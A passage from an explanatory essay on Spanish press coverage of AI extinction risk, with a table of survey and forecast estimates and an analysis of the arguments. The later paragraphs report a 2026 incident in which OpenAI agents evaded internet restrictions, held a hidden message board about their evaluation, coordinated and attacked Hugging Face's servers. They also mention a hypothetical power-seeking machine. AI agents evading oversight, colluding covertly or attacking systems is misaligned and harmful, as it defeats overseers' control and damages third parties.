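| Half of 1,580 AI researchers, surveyed in 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Not given | 10% or more |
| Metaculus, a forecasting community | Extinction or close to it | Before 2100 | 0.6% |

He also cited the four scientists Spanish readers knew as winners of Spain's Princess of Asturias Award in 2022 for deep learning. Hinton put the risk at 10% or 20%, and Yoshua Bengio put it at 20% in 2023. Demis Hassabis called it "definitely not zero", while Yann LeCun considered it smaller than the risk from an asteroid.

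The estimates support Llaneras's claim that Hubinger is no eccentric, but they measure different things. The researchers' figure includes a future in which people survive but have no control. The Metaculus figure is less than a sixteenth of Hubinger's, even though it covers more than seventy years and his covers ten. Llaneras also reported that Metaculus users consider AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 30%, just ahead of nuclear war at 29%. With biotechnology at 23% and climate at 10%, these numbers add up to 92%, so they are probably the chances that each would be the cause if a catastrophe happened, not the chances of one happening.

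Llaneras argued that the exact number matters less than it seems. Every powerful technology brings risks, as nuclear energy did, so it is enough to accept that AI is powerful. This is a good argument for taking precautions, since even 0.6% is a lot when the outcome is extinction. It helps less in deciding how much to give up for safety, because a government might reasonably stop development at a 10% risk but not at a much lower one.

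The introduction to his article mentions an incident that summer, when "a swarm of agents did what no one had asked". Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Sacristán (2026) describes what is evidently the same event in *¿Va a matarnos a todos la inteligencia artificial?*, a personal newsletter. About 1,200 OpenAI agents got around restrictions on their internet access and set up a hidden message board, where they exchanged thousands of messages about how OpenAI was evaluating them. They organised themselves with leaders and volunteers, and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a private company.

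Llaneras thinks the incident shows that machine intelligence and its dangers have the same source. The agents' messages about the evaluation served the goals OpenAI had given them, and the same ability to find unplanned ways to reach a goal makes agents useful. In 2023 Hinton had to ask El País's readers to imagine a machine that seeks power because power helps it finish its task. By 2026 Llaneras could start from a real incident, though breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than killing everyone.

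He also covered both present and future risks, whereas Oliver had made readers choose between them. In his account, AI's risks can be mundane, such as the effect of chatbots on children's education, or extreme, and both kinds follow from how powerful AI has become.
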